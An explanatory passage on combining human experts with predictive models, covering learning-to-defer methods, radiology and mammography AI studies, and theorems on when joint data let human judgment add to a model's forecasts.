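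Posture is visible in the photograph but is not one of the 33 features, so it is a missing input for a model that uses only those features. For a neural network that takes the photograph as input, posture would be at most an unlearned pattern. Saveski and colleagues chose not to try such a network because these networks are hard to interpret and might rely on irrelevant details of the scene. Whether an input is missing depends on what the model receives as X. If a hospital shrinks its X-rays before giving them to a model, a faint line lost in the shrinking is missing from the model's X, even though the hospital still has the original.

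### What newer image models change

A new model makes human judgment less useful only if it picks up the information people were adding. On the 500 Stanford X-rays, GPT-5.1 was almost as accurate as the radiologists at detecting atelectasis (77% compared with 78%), but it had a lower F1 score (0.59 compared with 0.69), which combines the share of actual cases found with the share of positive diagnoses that are correct. Accuracy and F1 together imply a correlation with the labels of about 0.43 for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0, and about 0.40 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same calculation gives 0.54 for the radiologists, close to the published 0.548. On this task, these general-purpose models performed worse than both the radiologists and the specialized models of 2021.

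The new models could still reduce what radiologists add. A less accurate model may provide information that the other eight lack, for the same reason that a less accurate physician may. One could add the new models' answers to F and split the 148 patients accordingly. If the radiologists were still informative within the smaller groups, neither generation of models would have captured what the radiologists see.

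For other findings, the gap was large even when the five labeling radiologists agreed. On 345 images with a unanimous vote about whether tubes, pacemakers or other devices were visible, the radiologists were right 98% of the time, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 were each right 72% of the time. The labels were not ambiguous and a pacemaker is plainly visible in the image, so the models had not learned the pattern.

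*ABRA* (2026) traces most of the difficulty to reading the images rather than operating the software. It tested AI agents that had to use radiology software and record findings, either by reading the images themselves or with the correct findings supplied. On annotation tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.00 out of 1 when it received the findings and 0.02 when it had to read the images. The highest score on real images was 0.25, by Gemini 3 Flash.

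Sometimes a network has the information it needs but does not use it. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested whether models that answer written questions about images could detect pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung. Two models answered no for all 864 X-rays, although 432 were positive. Two others found 38% and 67% of the positives. A simple linear formula applied to the failing models' internal activity could still detect the condition. The 864 patients are indistinguishable if F contains only those two models' answers, but adding the formula to F would separate many of them, so a radiologist's advantage over such a model could disappear without any new training on X-rays.

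Comparisons with clinicians give different answers depending on the model and the test:

- On 50 difficult cases in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), qualified radiologists were right 83% of the time, trainees 45%, and GPT-5, the best of the models tested, 30%. Newer models have since replaced it.
- A specialized model, Harrison.Rad 1, scored 85.67% on a simulation of a British qualifying exam for radiologists, according to *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026). Between 40% and 59% of human candidates pass that exam at the first attempt, and every other model in the comparison scored below 50%.
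- *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) compared the Gemma-4-26B model with three human readers on 80 questions. The readers scored 81%, 74% and 59%, and the model scored 69% on the 71 questions for which it has a result.

The gap between Harrison.Rad 1 and the general-purpose models suggests that training on radiology can recover much of what they miss. However, all these results are scores for whole tests. Whether a radiologist scores above or below a model overall, they may add to it on some images and add little on others. Researchers would have to publish the human readers' and models' answers for each image before others could measure how much the readers add within groups of images that a model cannot tell apart.

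### Adding notes to the inputs

Better training cannot supply a missing input, but hospitals can record more information. Harrison.Rad 1.5 takes a patient's earlier scans and clinical context as well as the current image, so a history of surgery could become part of X. Language models can add the information in written notes to X. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) states that physicians' and nurses' notes contain predictive information that structured records do not fully capture.

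Anderson, Bjarnadottir and Reyya (2025), in *Paging Dr. GPT*, measured how much such text can add. They had the language model GPT-4o-mini answer simple clinical questions about each patient from discharge summaries, then added the answers to a model that predicted deaths from standard records. The chance that the model ranked a patient who died above one who survived rose by an average of 5.1 percentage points. Among the tenth of patients it rated most at risk, the share who died was 29.9% higher than without the answers.

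Part of such a gain may not be available when a physician has to decide. A discharge summary describes the whole hospital stay, but an emergency physician decides whether to admit the patient before the stay begins. *ClinStructor* (2025) warns that notes can also reveal the outcome, for instance by stating that "the patient has passed away." A fair comparison would use only notes written before the physician made a prediction. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* similarly gives its model only what staff had documented by the time of the forecast.

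Anderson and colleagues compare models with other models, so their results do not show how much a physician would still add to a model that reads notes. To test this for the bleeding patients, one could add the notes written before the decision to X, form new groups, and check whether the decision to admit still predicts the outcome within them. The physicians' advantage should shrink if it came from asking about blood thinners and writing down the answer, but remain if it came from how a patient looked and nobody recorded that. A model that could question patients might learn about the blood thinners without a physician, but it would still lack whatever the physician noticed during the examination.

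Even if the advantage disappeared, the physician might still be contributing to the prediction. A physician's note records judgments as well as facts. It might say, for example, that a patient looks worse than the laboratory results suggest. A model that reads such a note is using the physician's prediction, and the physician's later decision will seem to add little because X already contains the reasoning behind it. If a hospital concluded that it no longer needed physicians to examine patients and stopped the examinations, it would also lose the notes on which the model's accuracy depended.

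## Deciding which cases go to the person

A hospital that has both a model and physicians can divide the work in three ways. It can use a deferral rule, which assigns each patient to either the model or a physician based on the patient's recorded inputs. It can show physicians the model's recommendation for every patient and let them override it. Or it can collect the model's prediction and a physician's judgment for every patient and combine them with a formula, as the regressions within indistinguishable groups do.

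These arrangements differ greatly in how they use a physician's knowledge. In the coin example, the algorithm's forecast was always closer to the truth than the expert's, so the best deferral rule never sends a case to the expert, and an expert who can override the algorithm should never do so. The expert's knowledge of U helps only when a formula uses both forecasts.

However, combining requires a person to examine every case, which is often impossible. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the example of Facebook and other platforms, where an algorithm filters out posts that are easy to recognize as inappropriate and human moderators screen the rest.

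### Learning to defer

Deferral rules grew out of rejection learning, which Mozannar and Sontag trace to work by Chow in 1970. In rejection learning, a model may decline to answer for a fixed penalty c, so it should answer only when its probability of being right is at least 1 − c, or 80% when c = 0.2. The rule doesn't account for how well anyone else would handle the declined cases.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed cost with the loss of the person who takes over, and called the result learning to defer. Let M be the model's prediction, and let s be 1 if the rule passes a case to the person and 0 otherwise. The loss of the whole system is the sum over all cases of

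(1 − s) × ℓ(Y, M) + s × ℓ(Y, Ŷ),

where ℓ measures how bad a prediction is for a given outcome. Training chooses the model and the deferral rule to make this sum small, taking the person's predictions as given. The person may have side information, but the rule has to choose s from X alone. If the person's loss is the same on every case, learning to defer reduces to rejection learning.

Madras and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. Rejection learning would pass those patients to a doctor. But if the model misdiagnoses 30% of them and the doctor misdiagnoses 40%, passing them on adds errors. The same reasoning applies if the doctor is biased against some group of patients. The researchers tested their method on simulated decision-makers because data on real decisions were hard to obtain.

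When the loss is the share of wrong answers, Mozannar and Sontag show that the best rule defers a case if

P(Ŷ = Y | X) ≥ the highest P(Y = y | X) over all outcomes y.

In other words, the person should decide if they are at least as likely to be right as the best guess from X. Minimizing the number of errors directly is computationally hard, so the researchers train an ordinary classifier with "defer" as an additional answer. Its loss on each past case is

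−log p(Y) − log p(defer) if the expert was right, and −log p(Y) if the expert was wrong,

where p is the probability the classifier gives to each answer. With enough data and no limit on the kind of model, the probabilities for a given X become proportional to the chance of each outcome and, for "defer," to the chance that the expert is right. If half of the patients with certain inputs have an adverse outcome and the physician is right about 70% of them, the three numbers are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, and the classifier defers.

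#### How this differs from indistinguishable groups

Learning to defer asks who is more accurate, whereas the regression within groups asks whether the person adds information. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients in an indistinguishable group have an adverse outcome, and a physician judges them as follows:

| Physician's prediction | Adverse outcome | No adverse outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 60 | 5 |
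| No | 20 | 15 |

The physician predicts the outcome correctly for 75 patients, and a model that predicts an adverse outcome for everyone is correct for 80, so the deferral rule never sends these cases to the physician. But the risk of an adverse outcome is 92% when the physician predicts one and 57% when the physician does not, and using these percentages as forecasts lowers the mean squared error from 0.160 to 0.132. If the hospital had only 65 beds for these patients, 60 of the patients in danger would get one if it followed the physician's predictions, compared with about 52 if it chose at random.

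Learning to defer has a different advantage in that it can fit the model to the cases the person will not handle. In the two-input example, where Y is 1 when exactly one input is 1, suppose a person knows the outcome whenever X₁ = 1 and tosses a coin otherwise. If the cases with X₁ = 1 go to the person, the model has to predict only the cases with X₁ = 0, where Y equals X₂, so the system makes no mistakes.

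Grouping by indistinguishability for linear functions would put all four cases together. Fitting one formula to the person's answers would then leave a mean squared error of 0.19. Theorem 4.1 still holds, because it compares the regression with a single model from F for the whole group, not with a model trained on part of it. A hospital that trained its model on everyone and added a deferral rule afterward would also miss the perfect solution. Mozannar and Sontag use a similar example to argue for training the model and the deferral rule together.

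### Limited time and correctable answers

The original methods treat each case separately, but a physician who takes one patient has less time for the next. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study a language model that can either answer a question or send it to a queue for experts. Their rule for deferring uses the length of the queue and the model's confidence, measured by how many of 20 sampled answers agree. The model defers when the expected loss from a wrong answer exceeds the combined loss from a review and the delay that one more question will cause.

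The main experiments use a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The experts can finish a question in 35% of rounds. If reviews were immediate, it would be worth deferring any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. With these delays, the cut-off never exceeds about 69%, and it falls as the queue grows.

The system also has to learn how much to rely on the model, but it gets feedback on an answer only when it defers the question to a person. If it relies on the model too early, it stops deferring and never gets the feedback needed to correct the mistake. The researchers' algorithm therefore assumes the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the reviews so far. This caution matters because a model's sampled answers can all agree and still be wrong. On a set of medical questions, two small language models were right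 only 79% and 68% of the time when all their sampled answers agreed.

Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right, so the benefit of asking them equals the model's error rate. For physicians, who can be wrong, the benefit would be how much their judgment improves decisions in a group. A hospital short of physicians' time could prioritize the groups with the largest improvement per minute.

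*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) addresses the waste of using an expert's answer unchanged. Its example is a weather model that tracks daily changes in temperature but always forecasts too high by the same amount. The forecasts look poor, but subtracting the constant error would make them useful. The system chooses an expert and a correction formula, pays for the answer, and then applies the formula. In the coin example, the right correction is to add 2X, which makes it worth asking an expert whom an ordinary deferral rule would never consult.

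A system that learns the correction and the deferral rule together can stop consulting an expert too early. Its early corrections are poor, so the expert looks useless, and if the system stops asking, it never gets the data to improve them. The researchers' method gives extra credit to experts whose usefulness is still uncertain. On four sets of forecasting data, the sum of its squared error and fees was about 2% to 7% lower than that of the best of seven methods that used experts' answers unchanged. However, the experts in these tests were simulated sensors and trained models. The theory also assumes that the best correction for an expert is a fixed function of known inputs, which would not hold for a physician who becomes more cautious after a lawsuit.

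A system can also choose what information the expert sees. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026), the rule selects both an expert and an additional source of information, because a source that corrects one expert's mistakes may not help another much. In medicine, such a rule would choose which physician to call and which test to order before the physician sees the patient.

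### Three choices for seven groups

For the bleeding patients, Alur and colleagues made one deferral decision for each of the seven groups from the depth-three trees. These trees could use the total Glasgow-Blatchford Score as well as its nine inputs. In each group, the hospital can admit everyone, send everyone home, or let the physician decide.

With three choices for each of seven groups, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies, few enough to examine them all. The same choices for the 669 groups with identical inputs would give a number of policies with 320 digits. Alur and colleagues evaluated the 2,187 policies on the 724 patients they had set aside, and highlighted two:

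| Policy | Decisions automated | Patients with an adverse outcome admitted | Other patients admitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians decide for everyone | 0% | 99.7% | 77.0% |
| Admit the highest-risk group, physicians decide the rest | 7.6% | 99.7% | 77.0% |
| Physicians decide for one group only | 86% | 97.4% | 53.6% |

The policy that automates 7.6% of decisions admits every patient in the group with a predicted risk of at least 90%, about 55 people. Physicians had also admitted all of them, so the policy matches their results exactly and saves the time these decisions take. Alur and colleagues suggest that it could also improve safety by ensuring that every such patient gets care immediately. It would do so only if a physician would otherwise have sent such a patient home.

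The policy that automates 86% of decisions consults physicians only in the group where their judgment seemed most informative. If 42% of the test patients had an adverse outcome, as in the full data, about 304 were in danger and 420 were not. Based on the percentages in the table, the policy would then avoid about 98 unnecessary admissions but send home eight patients in danger, compared with one for the physicians. US and international guidelines call for an algorithmic rule to catch at least 99% of patients in danger, which would allow three misses. This rules out the policy, as Alur and colleagues acknowledge.

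The policy avoids about 14 unnecessary admissions for each additional patient it misses. Leaving aside the physicians' time, a hospital should therefore prefer it to the physicians' decisions only if missing a patient is less than about 14 times as bad as admitting one unnecessarily. Similarly, within each group, letting physicians decide is better than admitting everyone if the unnecessary admissions they avoid would do more harm in total than the misses they make.

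Most of the reduction in unnecessary admissions may also have little to do with physicians. In the full data, admitting everyone with a score above 2, without consulting a physician, admitted 97% of the patients in danger and 57% of the others. The 86% policy is slightly better on both measures, but with only about 420 patients who were not in danger, a difference of three or four percentage points could easily be chance. The researchers also compared the 2,187 policies on the same patients they used to report the results, and the best of that many policies will usually look better on those patients than on new ones.

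The sample is too small to verify that any policy meets the 99% standard. One miss among 304 patients is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 1.8%, so these data alone cannot confirm that even the physicians meet it.

These policies were worth examining even though the physicians' decisions had not significantly improved squared error overall. Squared error averages over all seven groups and treats errors in both directions alike, but a hospital can consult physicians in just one group and choose how much weight to give misses. Alur and colleagues also grouped patients by score alone and found that physicians' decisions were informative at scores from 6 to 11 and just above and below the recommended cut-off of 2. A physician's opinion could be especially useful near the cut-off, because an automatic rule treats patients with almost the same score there in opposite ways.

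### When physicians can ignore the model

Physicians can often choose when to disregard a risk score. Alur and colleagues describe two who do so for different patients. One thinks the score gives too little weight to high blood pressure and ignores the score for patients with that condition. The other ignores it for anyone aged 65 or older. The most useful model for the first physician is the one with the lowest error on patients without high blood pressure, and for the second, the one with the lowest error on patients under 65. If the hospital is limited to, say, linear models, these may be two different models.

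The two-input example gives an extreme case. Let X₁ = 1 mean that a patient is 65 or older. Then Y equals X₂ for younger patients and 1 − X₂ for older ones. A model that predicts X₂ is therefore always right for a physician who uses it only for younger patients, and always wrong for one who uses it only for older patients.

A hospital can't practically build a separate model for every physician. If physicians might ignore the model for any set of patients, the only forecast that is best for all of them is the true average outcome for every X, which no hospital has enough data to learn. Theorem 6.1 makes the problem manageable by assuming that a simple rule describes when each physician follows the model. Each rule is a function π of the inputs, with π(X) = 1 for patients whose physician follows the model. The set of possible rules, Π, might be all shallow decision trees.

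The theorem requires groups that are α-indistinguishable for every habit π in Π and for every product f(X)π(X) of a model in F and a habit in Π. Then, for every group k, model f and habit π,

E_k[(Y − E_k[Y])² | π(X) = 1] ≤ E_k[(Y − f(X))² | π(X) = 1] + 6α / P_k(π(X) = 1).

P_k(π(X) = 1) is the share of patients in group k for whom the physician follows the model. For those patients, predicting the group's average outcome is therefore almost as good as using any model in F, even the one best suited to this physician.

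To see why, let P be the share of patients for whom the physician follows the model. Because π has almost no covariance with the outcome, the average outcome of these patients is within α/P of the group's average. Because the product fπ also has almost no covariance with the outcome, the covariance between f and the outcome among these patients is at most 2α/P. By the same argument as in Theorem 4.1, f can then improve on their average by at most 4α/P. Using the group's average instead of theirs adds at most another α/P, so the total is within the theorem's limit.

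The condition on products can require more groups. For linear functions, the four cases in the two-input example form a single indistinguishable group. But the product (1 − X₁)X₂ has a covariance of 0.125 with Y, so this group does not satisfy the condition. Splitting the cases by outcome satisfies it and makes the forecasts perfect for both physicians. With real patients, using more groups leaves fewer past cases in each.

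The guarantee weakens when a physician rarely follows the model. With α = 0.01, the extra term is 0.12 for a physician who follows the model for half of the group. If the physician follows it for less than about 24% of the group, the term exceeds 0.25, the largest squared error that a constant forecast of 0.5 can have. Alur and colleagues reply that a model's accuracy hardly matters to someone who ignores nearly all its recommendations.

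A more serious limit is that π depends only on X, whereas a physician may override the model because of something that is not in X. Suppose half of the patients in a group have an adverse outcome, and a physician overrides the model for the half who look most ill. If 70% of that half have an adverse outcome, only 30% of the other half do. The physician follows the model's forecast of 0.5 for the other half, where its mean squared error is 0.25, while a forecast of 0.3 would have an error of 0.21. This gap remains even if α is zero.

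Yet overrides of this kind are also the best reason to let people override recommendations. A deferral rule that uses only X has no record of the broken leg of Meehl's professor, so it cannot send his case to a person for that reason. A person who sees every recommendation can make that exception. Theorem 6.1 covers only the patients for whom the physician follows the model, so the overall benefit also depends on whether physicians override wisely.

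### Dividing mammograms by risk score

A randomized trial in Sweden tested a milder form of deferral, in which an algorithm's score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. European guidelines recommend two. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*).

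In the AI group, the system gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and for higher-risk examinations the system also marked suspicious areas. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the number of cancers behind the main results:

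| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This ruled out an increase of 20% or more, as the trial had set out to do. The trial did not establish a reduction, because the interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, although ecancer reports that AI-supported screening reduced these cancers by 12%.

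The improvement in sensitivity is better supported (p = 0.031). Still, radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Since the two groups were similar at the start, many of the extra cancers would probably have gone unnoticed for at least two years without AI. Finding them early could save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up would help show how common each outcome is.

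AI support also reduced the number of readings by 44.2%, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. If we count only first and second readings, about 12% of examinations in the AI group had a second reader. The effect on radiologists' working time is smaller, because screening is only part of their job. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a study of Norwegian breast centers, found that even halving the number of readings would have a low to moderate effect on total workload, since each reading takes 30 to 60 seconds. At that speed, AI support saved roughly 390 to 780 hours over 20 months in the Swedish trial.

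Other studies suggest that how a program divides the work affects its results. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, found that programs that used AI to decide which examinations needed more attention detected about as many cancers as before and called back 11% fewer women for further tests. Detection stayed stable partly because each study set its cut-off to preserve the program's usual sensitivity. Where AI replaced one of the two readers, the effect on callbacks ranged from a modest fall to a 90% rise, depending largely on how the program settled disagreements.

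#### What the trial cannot show about indistinguishable cases

The Swedish trial both assigned readers by score and showed radiologists the scores and marked suspicious areas, so its results do not separate the effects of these changes. At least one radiologist read every examination, so the trial had no AI-only group and could not directly measure what the radiologists added. The ScreenTrustCAD trial, which *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* also covers, did test AI alone. AI found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). As with the radiologists and X-ray models, similar totals do not show whether AI and the radiologists detect the same cancers.

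The Swedish rule also assigned a second reader to the images with the highest risk, though a second opinion may be most informative for other images. Physicians added nothing for the highest-risk bleeding patients. Similarly, a second radiologist might add little for the most obvious tumors and more for ambiguous images with lower scores. The trial could not detect this because only one radiologist read each image with a lower score.

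The group with standard double reading offers a better test. Two radiologists read each of those mammograms without AI, and researchers could now run the system on the same images. They would then have a score, two human readings and at least two years of follow-up for each of more than 50,000 women. Among women with the same score, they could check whether the second reading still predicts cancer once the first is known. The selective labels problem would remain, because a radiologist's suspicion leads to the tests that find a cancer. A slow-growing tumor that nobody suspected could be missing from the records two years later, which would make the radiologists look more informative than they were.

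## When combining two predictors is guaranteed to help

A hospital needs joint data to fit regressions within indistinguishable groups or to train a deferral rule, but it has none when it first buys a model. It may know only that the model and its physicians are each calibrated, so that, for example, 90% of the patients to whom either gives a probability of 0.9 have the outcome. It could average the two probabilities or use whichever is further from 0.5. Both rules look safe because each predictor's probabilities are correct on average.

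*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that neither rule is safe. The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns the calibrated probabilities of two or more predictors into a yes or a no. A predictor's answer is yes if its probability is above 0.5 and no if it is below. If, in every population of cases, a rule gets at least as many cases right as the least accurate predictor, then it must always give the same answer as one particular predictor, except when another predictor gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Apart from that exception, a rule that combines two predictors and beats both in one population must do worse than both in another.

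### Fifteen cases

Suppose predictors A and B forecast 15 cases:

| Cases | A's forecast | B's forecast | Positive outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 |

A gives 0.9 to ten cases, nine of them positive, and 0.4 to five cases, two of them positive, so it is calibrated. B's forecasts mirror A's, so B is calibrated too. Each gets 12 cases right, nine of the ten at 0.9 and three of the five at 0.4.

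When A and B disagree, their average is 0.65 and the more confident forecast is 0.9, so both rules answer yes. They are wrong in both of those cases and get 11 right, fewer than either predictor alone. Someone with joint data would have learned that the answer is no when A and B disagree, and would get 13 right.

But "disagreement means no" isn't a safe rule either. Imagine a reversed population with the same 15 pairs of forecasts, in which both disagreements turn out positive. So do eight of the nine cases where both forecasts are 0.9, and one of the four where both are 0.4. A and B are still calibrated, and each still gets 12 right. The rules trade places:

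| Answer when A and B disagree | Right in original population | Right in reversed population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always yes (averaging, or following the more confident) | 11 | 13 |
| Always no | 13 | 11 |
| A's answer | 12 | 12 |
| B's answer | 12 | 12 |

Nobody could tell the two populations apart using the forecasts alone, so the only safe choices are to always follow A or always follow B.

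A rule might still follow A for some pairs of probabilities and B for others. Peng and colleagues rule this out with a construction that works for any pair. Suppose the rule answers yes when A gives 0.9 and B gives 0.4, which goes against B. Take 32 cases:

- Three are negative, and A gives them 0.9 while B gives them 0.4.
- 27 are positive. A cannot distinguish them from the three negatives and gives them 0.9 too, while B gives them 1.
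- Two are positive. B cannot distinguish them from the three negatives and gives them 0.4 too, while A gives them 1.

Both predictors are calibrated. The rule is wrong about at least the three negatives. A is wrong about exactly those three, and B is wrong only about the two positives it gives 0.4. The rule therefore does worse than B and no better than A. If the rule disagrees with A for some other pair of probabilities, the same construction gives a population where the rule does worse than A and no better than B. In an equal mixture of the two populations, the rule does worse than both predictors.

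Certainty is an exception because calibration describes an average. In the original 15 cases, a forecast of 0.9 is right whenever the other predictor also gives 0.9 and wrong whenever the other gives 0.4. The same can happen at 0.99 but not at 1, because a calibrated predictor that gives a probability of 1 is right in every such case. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one party decide and the other only override obvious mistakes. However, past records can't fully confirm that someone's certainty is justified. A physician who was right in all of 300 earlier overrides could still have a true error rate of about 1%.

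The theorem also applies only to yes/no answers scored by accuracy. Under squared error, averaging two predictors never does worse than the worse predictor. The averaged forecast's squared error equals the average of the two predictors' squared errors, minus a quarter of the squared difference between their forecasts. This guarantee is weak, because averaging can still do worse than the better predictor, as it did in the coin example. In the original population, averaging lowers the mean squared error from 0.14 to 0.132, even though it gets one fewer case right.

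### What joint data add

The theorem is consistent with the guarantee for indistinguishable groups because only the guarantee relies on joint data. With joint data, we can fit a regression on the expert's predictions that is guaranteed to do almost as well as any available model, and often does better. To apply it to the 15 cases, we treat A as the only available model and B as the expert, and group the cases by A's two forecasts.

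In the original population, where A gives 0.9, the outcome is 1 if B gives 0.9 and 0 if B gives 0.4, so the regression has a slope of 2. Where A gives 0.4, the outcome is 0 if B gives 0.9 and is 1 half the time if B gives 0.4, so the slope is −1. A higher forecast from B is therefore good evidence for a positive outcome in the first group and evidence against it in the second. The resulting forecasts have a mean squared error of 0.067, less than half of A's. In the reversed population, the slopes would be about −0.2 and 1.5. The guarantee applies to the population that supplied the joint data, and the formula changes with the population, whereas a fixed rule has to use the same formula everywhere.

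Peng and colleagues identify independence as one other condition behind methods that work. If three jurors are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. Random forests, which average many decision trees, rely on some independence between the trees. But nobody can ensure that a physician and a model make unrelated mistakes, since they often use the same hemoglobin reading. Relying on joint data is therefore more dependable.

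### Different strengths in different regions

Joint data help only if there is something in them to learn. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, ask when a person who uses an algorithm can outperform both the algorithm and the same person unaided. They divide cases into regimes, which are types of case where the human's average loss and the algorithm's average loss are each constant. In regime i, the unaided human has loss hᵢ and the algorithm has loss aᵢ. The person who uses the algorithm is assumed to have a loss somewhere between them:

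combined loss = (1 − wᵢ)aᵢ + wᵢhᵢ, where the weight wᵢ is between 0 and 1.

Complementarity is then impossible if neither the human's loss nor the algorithm's loss varies between regimes, or if one predictor is at least as good as the other in every regime (Ferrario 2026, *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*). Either way, one predictor is never worse than the other, and a weighted average of two losses cannot fall below the smaller one. Complementarity therefore requires the human to be better in at least one regime and the algorithm to be better in at least one other.

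Even that is not sufficient. Donahue and colleagues give examples with two equally common regimes, in which the human's loss averages 0.75 and the algorithm's averages 0.50:

| | Human | Algorithm | Weight on human | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild differences, regime 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Mild differences, regime 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | | 0.53 |
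| Large differences, regime 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Large differences, regime 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | | 0.45 |

The person always puts 75% of the weight on the better predictor, but beats the algorithm only when the differences are large. To beat it when the differences are mild, the person would have to put more than 81% of the weight on the better predictor in each regime, whereas 68% is enough when they are large. With mild differences, someone who puts 90% of the weight on the worse predictor gets an average loss of 0.79, which is worse than using either predictor alone.

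Combining predictors may be unfair when regimes differ greatly, because a regime may correspond to a group of people. In the example with large differences, the combination improves on the unaided human overall but raises the loss in regime 2 from 0.35 to 0.46. If regime 2 consisted of older patients, they would have been better off without the algorithm. Donahue and colleagues report that complementarity always harms at least one group in this way. Under their definitions, a person who always followed the better predictor would avoid the harm, but they consider such a person unrealistic.

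The assumption that the combined loss lies between the other two is strong. It would rule out complementarity in the coin example, because the algorithm was better than the expert in every regime, yet the formula 2X + Ŷ predicted perfectly. The impossibility results apply to someone who decides how far to trust each predictor, not to a formula that uses one forecast to correct the other.

Ferrario makes a similar point with a stricter standard, which uses whichever of the two forecasts turned out closer to the outcome in each case. Picking one of the two forecasts can never beat this standard, and Ferrario proves that for yes/no outcomes and the usual losses, no forecast between the two can beat it either. In the original 15 cases, choosing in hindsight gives a total squared error of 1.45. The forecasts from joint data have a lower total, 1.00, which is possible because each lies outside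 the range of A's and B's. For example, when one gives 0.9 and the other 0.4, the best forecast is 0. The standard would be too harsh as a requirement for hospitals, since nobody can choose in hindsight. It is more useful as a limit on what better choices between two forecasts could achieve.

### Using an AI of unknown quality

Joint data are often scarce because outcomes are harder to obtain than forecasts. A scientist can have a language model predict the results of a thousand experiments and compare those predictions with their own, but must run the experiments to learn which were right. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) examines when a person in this position can use the AI and be sure of doing no worse than without it. The person knows how well their own forecasts track the truth and how closely the AI's forecasts resemble them, but not how well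 the AI's forecasts track the truth. This guarantee is weaker than complementarity, which also requires the person to beat the AI.

Write θ for the truth, φ_H for the human's forecast and φ_AI for the AI's. If all three follow normal distributions and the measure is squared error, the person can be sure of an improvement exactly when

γ < δ × Var(φ_H | θ) / Var(φ_H).

Here δ is the smallest value the person considers possible for the covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth. γ is the largest possible covariance between the two forecasters' errors, where an error is the part of a forecast that still varies once the truth is fixed. The fraction on the right is the share of the variation in the human's forecasts that is noise. In this model, it also equals the share of the variation in the truth that the human's forecasts leave unexplained.

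Suppose the truth has a variance of 1, the human's forecasts explain half of it, and δ is 0.3. The errors may then have a covariance of up to 0.15. If the forecasts explain 90% of the variance, the limit is only 0.03. A skilled person therefore has less reason to use an AI that might share their mistakes.

The condition comes from splitting the AI's forecast into a part the person could have predicted from their own forecast, which adds nothing, and a remainder, which can help. In the worst case, the remainder's covariance with the truth is the right-hand side of the inequality minus γ. If this worst-case covariance is positive, adding a small multiple of the remainder to the person's forecast always lowers the squared error. If the covariance might be negative, adding the remainder could increase the error. When the two forecasters' errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, γ is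 at most zero and any positive δ is enough.

Joint data remove this difficulty, because someone who knows the covariance between the remainder and the truth can benefit from any nonzero covariance, even a negative one.

Byun and Wilder extend the result to decisions about whether to invest in a project. Their rule overrides the person only when the AI's forecast would justify doing so under every possibility the person considers. They note that when errors are positively correlated, the inequality favors using the AI only where it is strong and the human is weak, which suggests automation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which studies people who neglect such correlation, likewise finds that the AI alone is best once its precision passes a threshold.

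#### Do people and language models make the same errors?

Byun and Wilder tested this with GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini on two sets of human forecasts. The first set was 7,383 forecasts from ForecastBench on questions from prediction markets and time series. The second was predicted effect sizes for 43 survey experiments in social science. Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.96 on ForecastBench and 0.22 on the survey experiments.

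The researchers then combined the two, using only as much of the model's forecast as their theory allowed. On ForecastBench, the combination had the same mean squared error as the human forecasts after recalibration, 0.154. On the survey experiments, the error fell by about 3%. They also tried prompts intended to make the models' errors differ from people's, such as asking a model to correct likely human mistakes. Only one prompt, which asked for contrarian reasoning on the survey experiments, made the correlation negative, changing it from 0.22 to −0.34. The combination's error was then about 6% lower than that of the human forecasts alone, even though the model's own error rose.

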